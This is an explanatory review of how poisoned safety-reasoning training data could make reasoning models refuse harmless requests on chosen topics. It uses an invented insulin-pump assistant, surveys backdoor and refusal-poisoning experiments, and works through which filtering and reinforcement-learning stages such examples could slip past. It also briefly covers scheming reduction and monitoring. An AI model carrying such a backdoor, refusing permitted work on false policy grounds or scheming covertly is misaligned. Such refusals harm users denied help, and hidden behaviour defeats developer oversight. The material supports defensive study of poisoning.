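# Poisoned Safety Reasoning That Makes AI Models Refuse Harmless Requests on Chosen Topics

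## What the attack is and what has been demonstrated

Poisoned safety reasoning is an attack on the training of AI language models. Developers use worked examples to teach some models to consult a written safety policy before answering. An attacker who adds corrupted examples could teach a model to refuse harmless requests about one topic, product or group, and to cite the policy as its reason. No published demonstration of the whole attack is known. Researchers have demonstrated parts of it on related systems, but how far those results apply to models trained this way has to be inferred.

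A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps, called its reasoning trace or chain of thought, before its final answer. A safety specification is the developer's written policy on what the model should answer, refuse or handle with care. *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024) describes the method of that name, which OpenAI used to train its o-series models to recall the relevant part of the specification and reason over it before answering. The training uses written examples first, then reinforcement learning (trial and reward). The part of the trace that states a rule and applies it to the request is the policy citation. One trace from the model o1 shows the method working as intended. A user asks, in a simple cipher, for payment methods that the police could not trace, and the model deciphers the message, checks it against the policy and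 concludes that it must refuse.

Safety training has changed somewhat since then. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) proposes training that focuses more on whether the output is safe than on the apparent intent of the prompt. Models trained this way still learn to refuse outright when no safe answer could satisfy the request.

Over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless request that the developer's own policy allows, and it can occur without an attacker. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) reports that R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, refused 1.6% of benign prompts from a test set called XSTest, while two versions with added safety training, STAR-1 and SafePATH, refused 36.4% and 41.2%. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) attributes such failures to harmless cues that become tied to refusal during ordinary safety training. Policy-based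 training does not always increase over-refusal. Guan and colleagues report that their o1 models over-refused less than GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, while also resisting more attempts to extract harmful answers. Because some over-refusal is normal, deliberately induced over-refusal could be mistaken for it.

Targeted over-refusal is over-refusal confined to a topic, product or group that an attacker chose. In a poisoning attack, this happens without the developer's knowledge, but a developer can also produce something similar on purpose. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) counts political censorship as over-refusal because the prompts are not inherently harmful.

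Data poisoning changes a model's behaviour by inserting or altering training examples, and the poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker controls. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, separate data poisoning from model poisoning, in which the attacker interferes with the training procedure and hands over a finished model. A backdoor is a trained-in behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called a trigger, so the model otherwise seems normal. *Rethinking Reasoning* (2025), a survey of backdoors, distinguishes explicit triggers, such as an inserted word or sentence, from implicit ones, such as a writing style or a pattern of syntax.

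### An invented example

Suppose a clinic offers its patients an assistant built on a reasoning model. The assistant answers questions about every brand of insulin pump but one. When a patient asks how often to change the tubing on that brand's pump, it apologises, declines to answer, and cites a medical-safety rule in its reasoning trace.

In a sound trace, the model recognizes that the question is about routine device use. It recalls that the specification restricts advice on an individual's treatment but permits general information. It then notes that the interval between changes is the kind of information in a user manual and answers, perhaps with a suggestion to check with the care team.

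The corrupted trace proceeds the same way until the brand name appears. The model then writes that questions about this pump are requests for individual treatment advice, cites the same rule and concludes that it must refuse. The rule is real and the steps are in the usual order. The only error is the sentence that classifies an ordinary question as a restricted one.

Medical advice is a natural place for such an error because the correct answer often depends on judgement already, so one more cautious judgement looks unremarkable. The specification that Guan and colleagues used has a category for regulated advice, including medical and legal advice, with detailed guidance on requests that the model should neither simply fulfil nor flatly refuse. Paired probes expose the error. Each consists of two test requests that are identical except for the topic, product or group they name. A model that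 explains one pump's tubing but declines to explain another's has failed the probe, even if each trace looks reasonable on its own.

### What sets the refusal off

In the pump assistant, the brand name alone triggers the refusal. Fendley and colleagues call this kind of topic-based trigger an "identity trigger". The attacker leaves the user's text unchanged and relies on the behaviour appearing whenever the chosen topic comes up. The attack therefore affects every patient who owns the pump, and anyone who thinks to compare brands can find the pattern. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025) induced this kind of refusal in ordinary chat models, on targets that included the Democratic Party and lawyers, using an attack they called Subversive Alignment Injection. They describe the attack as working without a backdoor, but under the broader definition above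 it has one, with the topic as its trigger.

A trigger phrase can also cause refusals by itself, whatever the topic. The assistant would then refuse any prompt containing the phrase, whether it asked about a pump or the weather. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) studied this version in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*. Their attacker poisons the model's fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples), then inserts an innocuous-looking sentence into the template that a user's software wraps around each request. This denies service to the targeted users. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) points out that in some attacks an ally of the poisoner types the trigger, while others depend on an honest user typing it by accident. When the topic itself is the trigger, honest users supply it whenever they ask about that topic.

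Finally, the attacker can require a topic together with a trigger. The assistant might decline questions about the excluded pump only when the patient is a child, or only when the message arrives through one hospital's template. Al Mamun and colleagues tried something close to this when they trained models to refuse questions about the Democratic Party only if they concerned healthcare policy. Adding a trigger means the attack affects fewer requests, but it also makes the attack harder to detect, because a tester who swaps brand names but never mentions a child would see two normal answers.

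### The mirror image

Poisoning can also cause the opposite failure, harmful compliance, in which the model answers a request that the policy says it should refuse. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) tests, among other cases, a backdoor that makes a model give helpful answers to malicious requests when the trigger appears. Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2024 that existing research dealt mostly with harmful compliance and had overlooked attacks that make models refuse harmless requests.

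Safety training teaches a model which requests to answer and which to refuse. Al Mamun and colleagues describe Subversive Alignment Injection as the reverse of an attack that makes a model answer dangerous requests, because it makes the model refuse benign requests on topics the attacker has chosen. An observer can recognize harmful compliance by the forbidden text it produces, but a false refusal looks like the short apology the model also gives when it is working correctly.

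### Who could insert the examples

In *Thought-Transfer*, Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who contributes to an open dataset. The attacker takes a reputable collection of reasoning traces, alters some of them and uploads the result to a public repository, where developers download it in good faith. OpenThoughts-114k, one public collection, has about 76,000 downloads a month. Traces often run to thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words), so checking them takes a lot of work. The popular collections listed in the paper contain general, mathematical and medical reasoning, so it is an inference, though a small one, that a safety dataset could be poisoned the same way. The risk is mainly to developers who build their safety training data from public material. Guan and colleagues used a model to generate OpenAI's examples and filtered them with a judge model,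 which scored the examples with access to the specification. An outside contributor would have no obvious way to insert altered traces into that process.

In distillation, a developer trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model, so whoever supplies the teacher may be able to pass its faults to the student. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) built teachers that refused nearly every request containing a trigger, then trained students on 3,000 teacher outputs at a time, none of them backdoor examples. Students trained on the teacher's generated text inherited essentially none of this behaviour, refusing 1.72% of triggered prompts on average, against 2.19% for the base models. But when students learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token, they refused as many as 85.5%, depending on the setting.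 The study tested most of these conditions with a single training run.

Mansurov and colleagues suggest that text fails to carry the backdoor when the sampled outputs contain no triggered behaviour for the student to learn from. Safety reasoning also reaches a student as text, but it may still carry a backdoor. If the trigger were a brand of insulin pump, and the developer's prompts included questions about that brand, a corrupted teacher would write its false refusals directly into the student's training set. Mansurov and colleagues did not test this case.

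Al Mamun and colleagues consider an attacker who supplies an adapter, a small set of additional weights that customises an existing model. The attacker trains it on poisoned data and posts it on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. A developer who installs the adapter never handles the training examples, so cannot inspect them. *Unreal Thinking* (2026) studies an adapter whose backdoor alters the reasoning trace as well as the final answer.

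Zhang and colleagues also consider an attacker who is an insider, either on the development team or at an outside company that fine-tunes models for others. With deliberative alignment, an insider might also gain access to the specification or the judge model, and would then have less need to get past either.

Another route requires only an ordinary user's access. Some developers update their safety classifiers (separate models that screen requests) by collecting new jailbreaks (prompts written to get round the safeguards) and having a language model write variants as training data. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Rapid Poison* that hidden instructions in submitted jailbreaks can make that model write harmless requests instead, which enter the training set labelled "unsafe". Eighteen poisoned submissions were enough to poison about 1% of a set of 6,000. After an attack aimed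 at the name ChatGPT, the classifier blocked 95% of harmless queries that mentioned it and fewer than 12% of those that mentioned Claude or Gemini. Huang and colleagues identify harming a competitor as a motive for such an attack. Their result is the closest to the insulin pump example in its choice of target, but this kind of classifier does not write reasoning or cite a policy.

### What experiments have shown

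A training example for a reasoning model consists of a query *q*, a chain of thought *c* and a response *r*. The published attacks differ in which of these they corrupt.

Experiments on refusal have corrupted the response, *r*. Al Mamun et al. and Zhang et al. each trained models on benign queries paired with refusals, and the models learned to refuse. Mansurov et al. used one fixed refusal sentence for their teacher models. Refusing benign queries had become common enough that *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) included it as a standard item in its suite of test backdoors. None of these attacks taught a model to reach the refusal by reasoning through a policy.

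Researchers have also corrupted reasoning traces (*c*) for purposes other than causing refusals. Chaudhari and colleagues altered only the traces, leaving the queries and the correct final answers unchanged. Their models, which had 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, then inserted advertisements, conceptual errors or insecure code when asked about subjects absent from the poisoned data. The attack succeeded on more than 70% of target tasks. The models' scores on standard reasoning benchmarks also rose by 10–15%, which would encourage developers to adopt the data.

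A policy-citing attack would corrupt both the reasoning trace *c* and the response *r*, so that the model misapplies a rule in its trace and then refuses. Eight searches of arXiv in October 2026 found no study that does this, but work published elsewhere or kept inside a company may exist.

The combination is plausible because both halves work separately, but there are reasons to doubt that they would work as well together. *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated* (2025) found poisoning through the trace difficult, partly because a model's internal reasoning, its visible trace and the reasoning behind its final answer do not fully match. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) cautions that findings from models without traces do not transfer directly, since a reasoning model can decide to refuse at any point as it reasons. Chaudhari and colleagues mention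 an earlier attempt to use topics as triggers in reasoning models, which succeeded only 5% to 15% of the time. However, that attempt kept the responses in its poisoned examples clean, and an attacker who wants refusals would have no reason to accept that restriction.

The closest documented case involves no attacker. *R1-ACT* (2025) reports that STAR-1, whose training follows the deliberative approach, refused a harmless request because it contained the word "weed". This is only one example, and "weed" does have a second meaning that a drugs policy covers. Nobody has shown that poisoned traces could make a model treat a term without such a meaning, such as the name of an insulin pump, as if it had one.

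## How corrupted reasoning could pass through safety training

A corrupted example has to pass through several stages of safety training before it can affect the finished model. Guan and colleagues describe these stages for OpenAI's models in enough detail to infer how each would affect a false refusal like the one in the insulin pump example. They did not test poisoned data, so all claims here about what would happen to corrupted examples are inferences.

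### Writing the examples

The process starts with a collection of prompts, each labelled with a safety category such as self-harm, extremism or regulated advice. The whole specification is too long to show a model at once, because the detailed policy for a single category is 5,000 to 10,000 tokens long. For each prompt, OpenAI therefore puts together a shorter version with the detailed policy for the prompt's category and a summary of the rest. Under the policy, requests that need careful handling should get a "safe completion", a reply that follows guidelines for the topic.

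A reasoning model with no safety training then receives the prompt and the shortened specification. Its instructions are to cite only the relevant passages and decide how to respond. It writes a reasoning trace and an answer.

A wrong category label could make a false refusal more likely at this stage. If someone labelled a routine question about pump tubing as illicit behaviour, the model would read detailed rules about wrongdoing and only a summary of the rules about medical advice, though it would probably still notice that the question was harmless. An attacker who supplies finished traces, for example through a public dataset, skips this stage.

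### Four ways to cite a policy wrongly

A corrupted trace has to misuse the policy to get from a harmless question to a refusal. The crudest way is to invent a rule. For example, the trace might claim that the policy forbids discussing medical devices by brand. Anyone with the full specification could check that it contains no such rule. OpenAI's judge model is given detailed rules for only one category, so it could not rule out that the invented rule belongs to another.

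A trace can also misquote a real rule, for instance by dropping an exception. A rule that restricts advice on an individual's treatment but permits general information could be misquoted as one that restricts medical information. Comparing the trace with the specification would expose the missing exception, but sound traces are often loose about wording too. When a user asked how to make a convincing disabled parking permit, o1 reasoned that policy required a refusal but quoted no rule in its trace. A check that rejected every inexact citation would therefore discard many good examples. OpenAI also updated its guidelines for safe completions between o1-preview and o1, so an old example can misstate the current rule without any tampering.

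The pump trace cites a real rule accurately but applies it to facts that do not fit. Comparing the citation with the specification would therefore reveal no error. Finding the error requires rereading the patient's question and judging whether it really is a request for individual treatment advice. A comparison with other brands would help, but a judge that scores one example at a time cannot make it.

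Finally, a trace can follow a real rule when another rule should override it. Guan and colleagues print a trace that nearly does this. The user asks the model to translate a one-line request for a kind of sexual story that the policy bans in any form. However, the policy also lets the model translate or otherwise transform text the user supplies, even if the model would not be allowed to write that text itself. The model recalls the ban, doubts whether the exception can apply to such a strict rule, decides that it does, and translates the line. If the model had stopped at the doubt and refused, the trace would have cited only real rules and still reached the wrong answer.

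A judge can catch that error only by checking both rules and applying the one that takes precedence. Models also make this error without poisoning. GPT-4o refused 72% of the requests in a test set built around this exception. A reviewer who found a corrupted example could easily mistake it for an ordinary error.

### What the filters look for

In OpenAI's process, the judge model reads the prompt, the trace and the answer alongside the shortened specification. It rates the answer's correctness, helpfulness and compliance with the policy, as well as the quality of the reasoning. It scores every example several times, and the process uses the lowest score because any single reading might miss a fault.

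Suppose one reading has a 30% chance of spotting the false step in the pump trace. Four independent readings would all miss it about 24% of the time (0.7⁴). But four readings by the same model are not independent. If the judge accepts the misapplied rule once, it will probably accept it again, so the chance that all four miss it could be much closer to 70%.

Some prompts come with a label, supplied by a person or another model, that gives the ideal response. The judge receives this label as another AI's opinion and must state whether it agrees. Guan and colleagues chose this arrangement because the labels can be wrong. It would also offer some protection against deliberately false labels, though they do not report how often the judge overruled a label.

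The judge's main advantage is that it can check whether the policy required a refusal. A filter that looks only for harmful content will accept any refusal, because a refusal contains nothing harmful.

*THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses a filter of that simpler kind. In this method, a reasoning model writes its own safety training data from prompts already labeled harmful or harmless. When a prompt is labeled harmful, the researchers also tell the model that the prompt is harmful and that it should refuse. They add no instruction to prompts labeled harmless. Llama-Guard-3, a separate model that classifies responses as safe or unsafe, then removes the unsafe ones. It removed few responses from the larger models. For Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, it rejected 0.16% of the responses to harmful prompts and 0.74% of the responses to harmless ones.

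This makes the labels very important. If the pump question were labeled "harmful", the added instruction would push the model to find a reason to refuse, and nothing in the refusal would cause Llama-Guard-3 to reject it. The filter also cannot lower the share of refusals in the data. If a share *r* of all responses are refusals, and the filter accepts a share *a* of all responses, including every refusal, then refusals make up *r*/*a* of the accepted data. Since *a* is at most 1, *r*/*a* is never less than *r*.

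The false refusal would also be in the model's own style. Lee and colleagues measured perplexity, roughly how surprising text is to a model. For Qwen3-1.7B, their training data scored 1.55, while data from a larger teacher model scored 7.35. A developer who screened for text unlike the model's own would be unlikely to notice the false refusal.

The more surprising data came from *STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026), which has a much stricter filter. Wang and colleagues began with about 41,000 harmful requests from 18 sources. GPT-4o sorted the requests into eight safety categories, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote a reasoning trace and an answer for each request, given the policy for its category. GPT-4o then gave each result separate scores out of 10 for safety compliance, for using only the relevant rules, and for reasoning that was logical and consistent with the answer. Only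 2,368 examples scored 10 on all three. Wang and colleagues cut these to 1,000 while keeping a balance of sources and categories.

This filter would probably catch an invented rule, because the rule would not be in the policy that the scorer was reading. A misapplied rule might pass more easily. Once a reader accepts that the tubing question is a request for treatment advice, the rest of the pump trace is logical, and its conclusion matches its answer. The compliance score includes helpfulness, which could count against a needless refusal, but none of the three criteria directly measures whether the request deserved to be refused. Wang and colleagues had little need to check this, since they had collected only harmful requests. If a harmless request got in by mistake, it would next be sorted by type of harm. Medical advice is not among the eight categories, so the pump question would be assigned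 a policy written for something else.

Strict filtering did not prevent over-refusal in STAR-1, even without an attacker. Wang and colleagues found that two models trained on the dataset accepted an average of only 68.9% of harmless XSTest prompts. They then had GPT-4o write harmless variants of the dataset's harmful requests and added as many as 915 of these, with answers, to the training data. This raised the average acceptance rate to 78.1% but lowered the average safety score from 94.0% to 90.3%.

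ThinkSafe has the weaker filter, but models trained with it refused fewer harmless prompts than models trained on STAR-1. In Lee and colleagues' tests on four sizes of Qwen3, refusal rates on harmless XSTest prompts were 1.2% to 6.4% with ThinkSafe and 6.8% to 22.4% with STAR-1. A likely reason is that ThinkSafe's training data includes harmless prompts with ordinary answers, although the two methods also differ in other ways. The figures also depend heavily on the set-up. For STAR-1 on the 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill model, Lee and colleagues measured 2.4%, far below the 36.4% reported elsewhere. They trained a small adapter, whereas Wang and colleagues retrained the whole model, which may explain part of the gap. All of these figures are averages over many subjects, so a model could score well while refusing every question about one subject, such as a particular pump.

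Some filters do not check whether the decision to refuse or comply was correct. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, wanted to stop safety training from damaging a model's general reasoning. They had the model restate existing safety traces in its own words, then checked each new version for excessive length and for phrases in which the model commented on its instructions. They replaced any version that failed with the original, so the process never removed an example. The model rewrote each trace without seeing the user's request, so it could not tell whether a refusal was justified. This process would make the wording of a false refusal more natural but keep its conclusion.

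Researchers have found that traces can pass even a judge that reads them alongside the principles and still teach the model an unwanted behaviour, which then appears on a different kind of task. Their experiment did not involve refusals, but it shows that a passing score does not prove that an example is sound.

### Training with the specification removed

After filtering, OpenAI removes the specification from the prompts and trains the model on the user's prompt, the trace and the answer. The model therefore has to learn to recall the policy without seeing it.

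A corrupted example would do its damage during training, when the model cannot see the specification. A model or judge with access to the specification can compare a false citation with the real text, but during training the model learns what the policy means largely from the examples. If every example about one brand of pump treats ordinary questions as requests for treatment advice, the model may learn that this is how the rule works. Examples that apply the rule correctly to other pumps might prevent the error from spreading to those pumps while leaving it in place for the brand that the attacker chose.

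Guan and colleagues tested how often traces referred to the right part of the policy. They extracted the sentences that mentioned a policy and had another model identify which safety category they came from. After safety training, the category was correct for 75% of the prompts that called for a refusal, up from 27% without it. The figure was 91% for prompts that called for a safe completion and 54% for prompts the model should simply answer, which is less of a concern because many of those need no policy. The results show that this training is good at teaching a model which policy to bring up, but the test does not measure whether the model applies the policy correctly. A false refusal of the pump question that cited the policy on medical advice would count as a success.

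A developer might try to repair a poisoned model by putting the specification back into its prompt after training. Guan and colleagues tested a similar approach by giving summaries of all the policies to a model with no safety training. That model followed the policies less reliably than one trained through deliberative alignment, particularly on response style. They did not test whether the written policy would override a false lesson that a model had already learned.

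### Whether reinforcement learning would undo the damage

In the last stage, the model answers another set of safety-related prompts, and the judge scores the answers using the specification. This time the judge does not see the reasoning trace. Guan and colleagues hid it because rewarding a model for how its reasoning looks might encourage deceptive reasoning. They used this reward to train o1 and o3-mini, but not the earlier o1-preview.

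With the trace hidden, the judge can neither detect a wrong citation nor be misled by one. OpenAI's style guidelines limit a flat refusal to a brief apology and statement that the model cannot help. The judge would see a question about pump tubing followed by an apology, and would have to decide from the policy alone whether refusing was right. A misapplied rule might be easier to catch at this stage than during filtering, when the judge reads the whole argument for refusing.

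However, the judge scores only the model's answers to training prompts. Reinforcement learning trains the model to increase its average reward, *J* = Σ *D*(*x*)*R*(*x*), where *D*(*x*) is the share of training prompts that are *x* and *R*(*x*) is the average score of the model's answers to *x*. If no training prompt mentions the pump, *D*(*x*) is zero for every question about it, so the model can refuse all such questions without reducing *J*. A set of safety-related prompts may well contain no routine questions about a particular brand of medical device.

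Safety training is even less likely to correct the refusal directly if the refusal also needs a trigger, such as one hospital's template. Training prompts that mention the pump but lack the template would get normal answers and normal rewards, so there would be no refusal to correct.

Even when the right prompt is present, training can reward a better answer only if the model produces one. If the model refuses a question 99% of the time, the chance of at least one real answer in eight attempts is about 8%. Some methods learn by comparing the scores of several attempts at the same prompt, so eight equally bad refusals give them no useful signal.

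Whether corrupted reasoning survives safety training also depends on what the reward measures. Lee and colleagues compared ThinkSafe with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method. Their GRPO reward combined a guard model's safety score with a score for correct formatting, so a correctly formatted refusal of a harmless question would score as well as a good answer. Their version of GRPO also penalised the model for moving too far from its starting point, which would favour keeping any false refusals the starting model already had.

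Safety lessons often carry over to new situations, which is the best reason to expect safety training to repair some of the corrupted reasoning. Guan and colleagues trained a version of o1-mini on safety data with all non-English and encoded examples removed, then tested it on both kinds of jailbreak. It scored 97% on encoded jailbreaks, compared with 95% for a model trained on all the data and 65% for a model with no safety training. On jailbreaks in other languages, it scored 69%, compared with 68% and 44% for the same two models. Lessons about answering harmless questions might also carry over, even to a pump that the training never mentions, but these tests measured only whether models refused harmful requests. A false lesson could spread in the same way, for instance from English questions about the pump to French ones.

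The published over-refusal results suggest that the general pressure to answer is uneven. The table shows the share of harmless requests that each model did not refuse in Guan and colleagues' tests.

| Test set | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 88% | 97.6% | 93% | 90% |
| Transforming text that the user supplied | 28% | 72% | 89% | 89% |
| Other requests that OpenAI's policy allows | 69% | 87% | 84% | 83% |

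The advantage over GPT-4o held on every test, but o1, which was trained with the extra reward from the judge, did slightly worse than o1-preview on two of the three. The models differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. In a separate experiment on a version of o1-mini, Guan and colleagues found that safety training as a whole increased over-refusal. Developers would be unwise to rely on this kind of training to remove false refusals that nobody was looking for.

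OpenAI has since used deliberative alignment to reduce scheming, which means pretending to be aligned while pursuing another goal. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes training versions of o3 and o4-mini on a specification against scheming. In tests, covert actions such as withholding relevant information fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, but rare, serious failures remained. A model can therefore improve greatly on average and still keep a few bad behaviours, and training could easily miss a refusal confined to one product in the same way.

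More recently, OpenAI has put more emphasis on monitoring. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company evaluates, during training and before deployment, how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. The poisoned pump assistant would be an unusual case for such a monitor because the false reason for refusing appears openly in its trace. To catch it, the monitor would have to check whether the rule applied to the patient's question.

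## Experiments that taught models to refuse harmless requests

Researchers have taught language models to refuse harmless requests by corrupting some of the answers in their training data. The earliest experiments, in 2023, produced models that refused requests on any subject. In 2024 researchers trained models to refuse when a trigger was present, and in 2025 they limited the refusals to a single topic or group, as an attacker would need to do for the insulin pump.

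### Refusals on any subject

*On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced AutoPoison, a method in which a second language model writes the corrupted answers. The researchers started with 52,000 training examples, each an instruction with an answer, and poisoned 1% to 10% of them (520 to 5,200). In the poisoned examples, they kept the instruction but had GPT-3.5 write a new answer explaining why it could not help. They then trained three OPT models, with 350 million, 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. Developers have long since replaced models like these, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

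The poisoned models also refused questions that were not in the training data. When asked which US state is the largest, one replied that it had no real-time information and could not browse the internet. Language models often have those limits, but the question doesn't require live information. The corrupted pump trace contains a similar error, but the OPT models gave their reasons in the answer itself and cited limits on their abilities rather than a safety policy.

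For comparison, the researchers also trained models to refuse every poisoned instruction with the same sentence. They scored all the models by counting "informative" refusals, meaning refusals that gave a reason. Models trained on the fixed sentence scored badly, and adding more examples of it to the training data lowered their scores further. The sentence gave no reason specific to the question, so a model that repeated it every time would have scored close to zero. The low scores therefore don't show that the models failed to learn it.

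Another measurement suggests that the fixed refusal did spread to new questions. The researchers calculated a coherence score, which measures how closely a response relates to its instruction. Answers from the unpoisoned 6.7-billion-parameter model averaged 0.68. With 10% of the training data poisoned with the fixed sentence, the average fell to 0.60. The sentence itself scored only 0.04 in the training data. If the model's ordinary answers still averaged 0.68, about one answer in eight would have to be the fixed refusal to produce that drop (0.08 ÷ 0.64). This estimate is rough, but the drop is hard to explain if the model had learned nothing.

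Refusals with specific reasons were much better disguised than the fixed sentence. In the training data, their coherence score was 0.59, close to the original answers' 0.62. Their perplexity, a measure of how surprising text is to a language model, was 3.68, against 3.90 for the original answers and 8.32 for the fixed sentence. A filter for surprising text would therefore tend to remove good answers before these refusals. But on MAUVE, which measures how similar two collections of text are, the original answers scored 1.00, the refusals with reasons 0.34 and the fixed sentence 0.004. A developer who could isolate the poisoned examples would see that they were unusual as a group, but isolating them is difficult.

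The poisoned models' own output showed the same contrast. At the 10% poisoning rate, the largest model scored 0.80 on MAUVE after training on refusals with reasons, close to the unpoisoned model's 0.81. After training on the fixed sentence, it scored 0.59.

The reasons given for refusing disguised the behaviour and probably also helped it generalise. A model can learn a fixed refusal by memorising one sentence, whereas refusals that address each question train it to find grounds for refusing in the question itself. Training on policy citations might have a similar effect.

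AutoPoison's weakness for an attacker is that the refusals are untargeted. The researchers chose the poisoned instructions at random, so the models had no topic or phrase to associate with refusing. One model declined to explain in detail how aeroplanes fly, and ordinary users would soon run into refusals like that.

### Refusals set off by a trigger

A trigger is something the model learns to associate with refusing. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues tested poisoning with and without a trigger, using OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They first used only ten examples, each pairing a safe request with a refusal. GPT-3.5 then refused 57.4% of safe test requests, which covered programming, mathematics and reading comprehension, while GPT-4o refused 2.3%.

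Zhang and colleagues then used 20 examples, which included requests with the trigger sentence followed by a refusal and requests without it followed by a normal answer. When the trigger was present, GPT-3.5 refused 77.8% of safe requests and GPT-4o refused 12.5%. The trigger may have made the pattern easier to learn, but the models also had twice as many examples. Zhang and colleagues do not report how often these models refused requests without the trigger, so their results do not show how well the normal answers limited refusals to requests with it.

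Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o resisted the attack because it is better at reasoning, but this is a guess, since the two models differ in many ways. GPT-4o also does not write a reasoning trace before answering, so its resistance is weak evidence of how models that write one would respond.

In *BackdoorLLM*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained adapters for four open chat models on a mixture of normal examples and examples in which a trigger led to a refusal. They then measured refusals with and without the trigger. They took 500 training instructions and 200 test instructions from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday requests. The table shows how often each model refused when the trigger was present.

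| Trigger | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A made-up word at a random position | 94.5% | 91.5% | 91.6% | 92.1% |
| A phrase mentioning OpenAI | 99.0% | 90.9% | 93.4% | 92.4% |
| A phrase giving the year as 2024 | 54.9% | 93.3% | 45.2% | 58.3% |
| One of these three, chosen at random | 89.9% | 92.7% | 90.6% | 95.9% |
| All three together | 82.2% | 82.2% | 89.6% | 87.8% |

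Without the trigger, no poisoned model refused more than 3.5% of requests. The original models refused at most 1.25%, with or without the trigger. For most triggers, the poisoned models therefore refused often when the trigger was present and rarely otherwise.

The phrase about the year was much less reliable on three of the four models. In a separate test by Li and colleagues, the same phrase changed the sentiment of a model's answers only 5% to 13% of the time, far less often than it caused refusals. Discussing that test, they suggest that a number such as "2024" has too little distinctive meaning for a model to connect it firmly with a behaviour.

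Li and colleagues placed the phrase about OpenAI at the start of instructions on any subject, so the model only had to recognise a fixed string of words, not that a question was about OpenAI. An attack on the pump would need the model to recognise the subject, because patients would describe the pump in their own words.

These tests may also have used a high proportion of poisoned data. For a related attack that made models answer harmful requests, Li and colleagues trained on 400 examples with the trigger and 400 without it. If the refusal tests used a similar mix, about half of their training examples were poisoned. An attacker who could add only a few examples to a large dataset would have a harder task.

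### Refusals aimed at a topic or group

In 2025, Al Mamun and colleagues attempted that harder task with Subversive Alignment Injection. Their targets were men, the Democratic Party, gamers and lawyers. Anyone might ask about the first two. For the other two, the training questions were ones that a gamer or lawyer would ask, so the model had to recognise the kind of user from the content of the request.

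The training set had 10,000 examples. Of these, 8,500 were ordinary instructions with answers from Alpaca, 300 were standard safety examples that taught the model to refuse harmful requests, and 1,200 were attack examples. GPT-4o wrote the attack examples, which covered many subjects for each target. Al Mamun and colleagues used the full set to train adapters for Llama-7B, Llama-13B, Llama2-7B and Falcon-7B.

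For two of the targets, the attack data also included questions that the model should answer. Al Mamun and colleagues took the refused questions about men, rewrote them to be about women or another gender, and supplied useful answers. They did the same with the refused questions about the Democratic Party, replacing its name with those of other parties.

The pump example shows why the attacker includes these answered questions. Suppose every poisoned example asks about changing the tubing on one brand of pump, and the answer is always a refusal. A model could learn to refuse questions about that brand, about tubing, or about insulin pumps in general, since all three rules fit the examples. Adding the same question about another brand, with a normal answer, rules out the last two and leaves only the brand name to predict the refusal. These pairs have the same structure as paired probes, but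 the attacker uses them to teach the model a distinction instead of testing for one.

Al Mamun and colleagues say that the answered examples make the attack more effective, but they do not report results without them. Their results for gamers and lawyers suggest that these examples are not always necessary. The paper describes no matching answered questions for those targets, yet the models still refused very few requests outside them. The 8,500 ordinary examples may have provided enough contrast.

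Al Mamun and colleagues measured refusals by looking for answers that began with an apology or a similar phrase, then having GPT-4 check that no useful information followed. They tested each target with 100 questions and with a second version of the same questions that named other groups. Each cell in the table gives the refusal rate for the target, followed by the rate for other topics.

| Target | Llama-7B | Llama-13B | Llama2-7B | Falcon-7B |
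|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic Party | 91% / 1.5% | 93% / 1% | 93% / 2% | 90% / 2.5% |
| Men | 87% / 2% | 88% / 3% | 88% / 3% | 86% / 2% |
| Gamers | 88% / 4% | 90% / 4% | 90% / 2% | 89% / 3% |
| Lawyers | 85% / 3% | 88% / 1% | 91% / 1% | 88% / 2% |

Refusal rates averaged over the four targets ranged from 87.75% for Llama-7B to 90.5% for Llama2-7B, while the rates for other topics were between 2% and 3%. The paper also reports the demographic parity difference, which is the gap between two groups in how often they receive a favourable outcome (here, an answer). For Llama2-7B, this gap was 88.5 percentage points (90.5 − 2).

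On 200 harmful prompts, the poisoned models' safety scores ranged from 87 to 96 out of 100, which Al Mamun and colleagues describe as comparable to models without poisoning. General helpfulness scores also remained similar, so a developer who relied on standard tests would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

The refusals spread further beyond the targeted topics when the attacker controlled only part of the training process. In federated learning, several participants train copies of a model on their own private data and send the changes to a central server, which combines them. Al Mamun and colleagues tested the attack in this setting with ten participants training Llama2-7B. When one malicious participant poisoned only their own data, the combined model refused an average of 58.75% of questions about the targets and just under 10% of others. When two malicious participants targeted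 the Democratic Party, it refused 95% of questions about the party but also 13% of questions on other topics. Users would notice refusals on that scale more easily.

### How much poisoned data the attack needs

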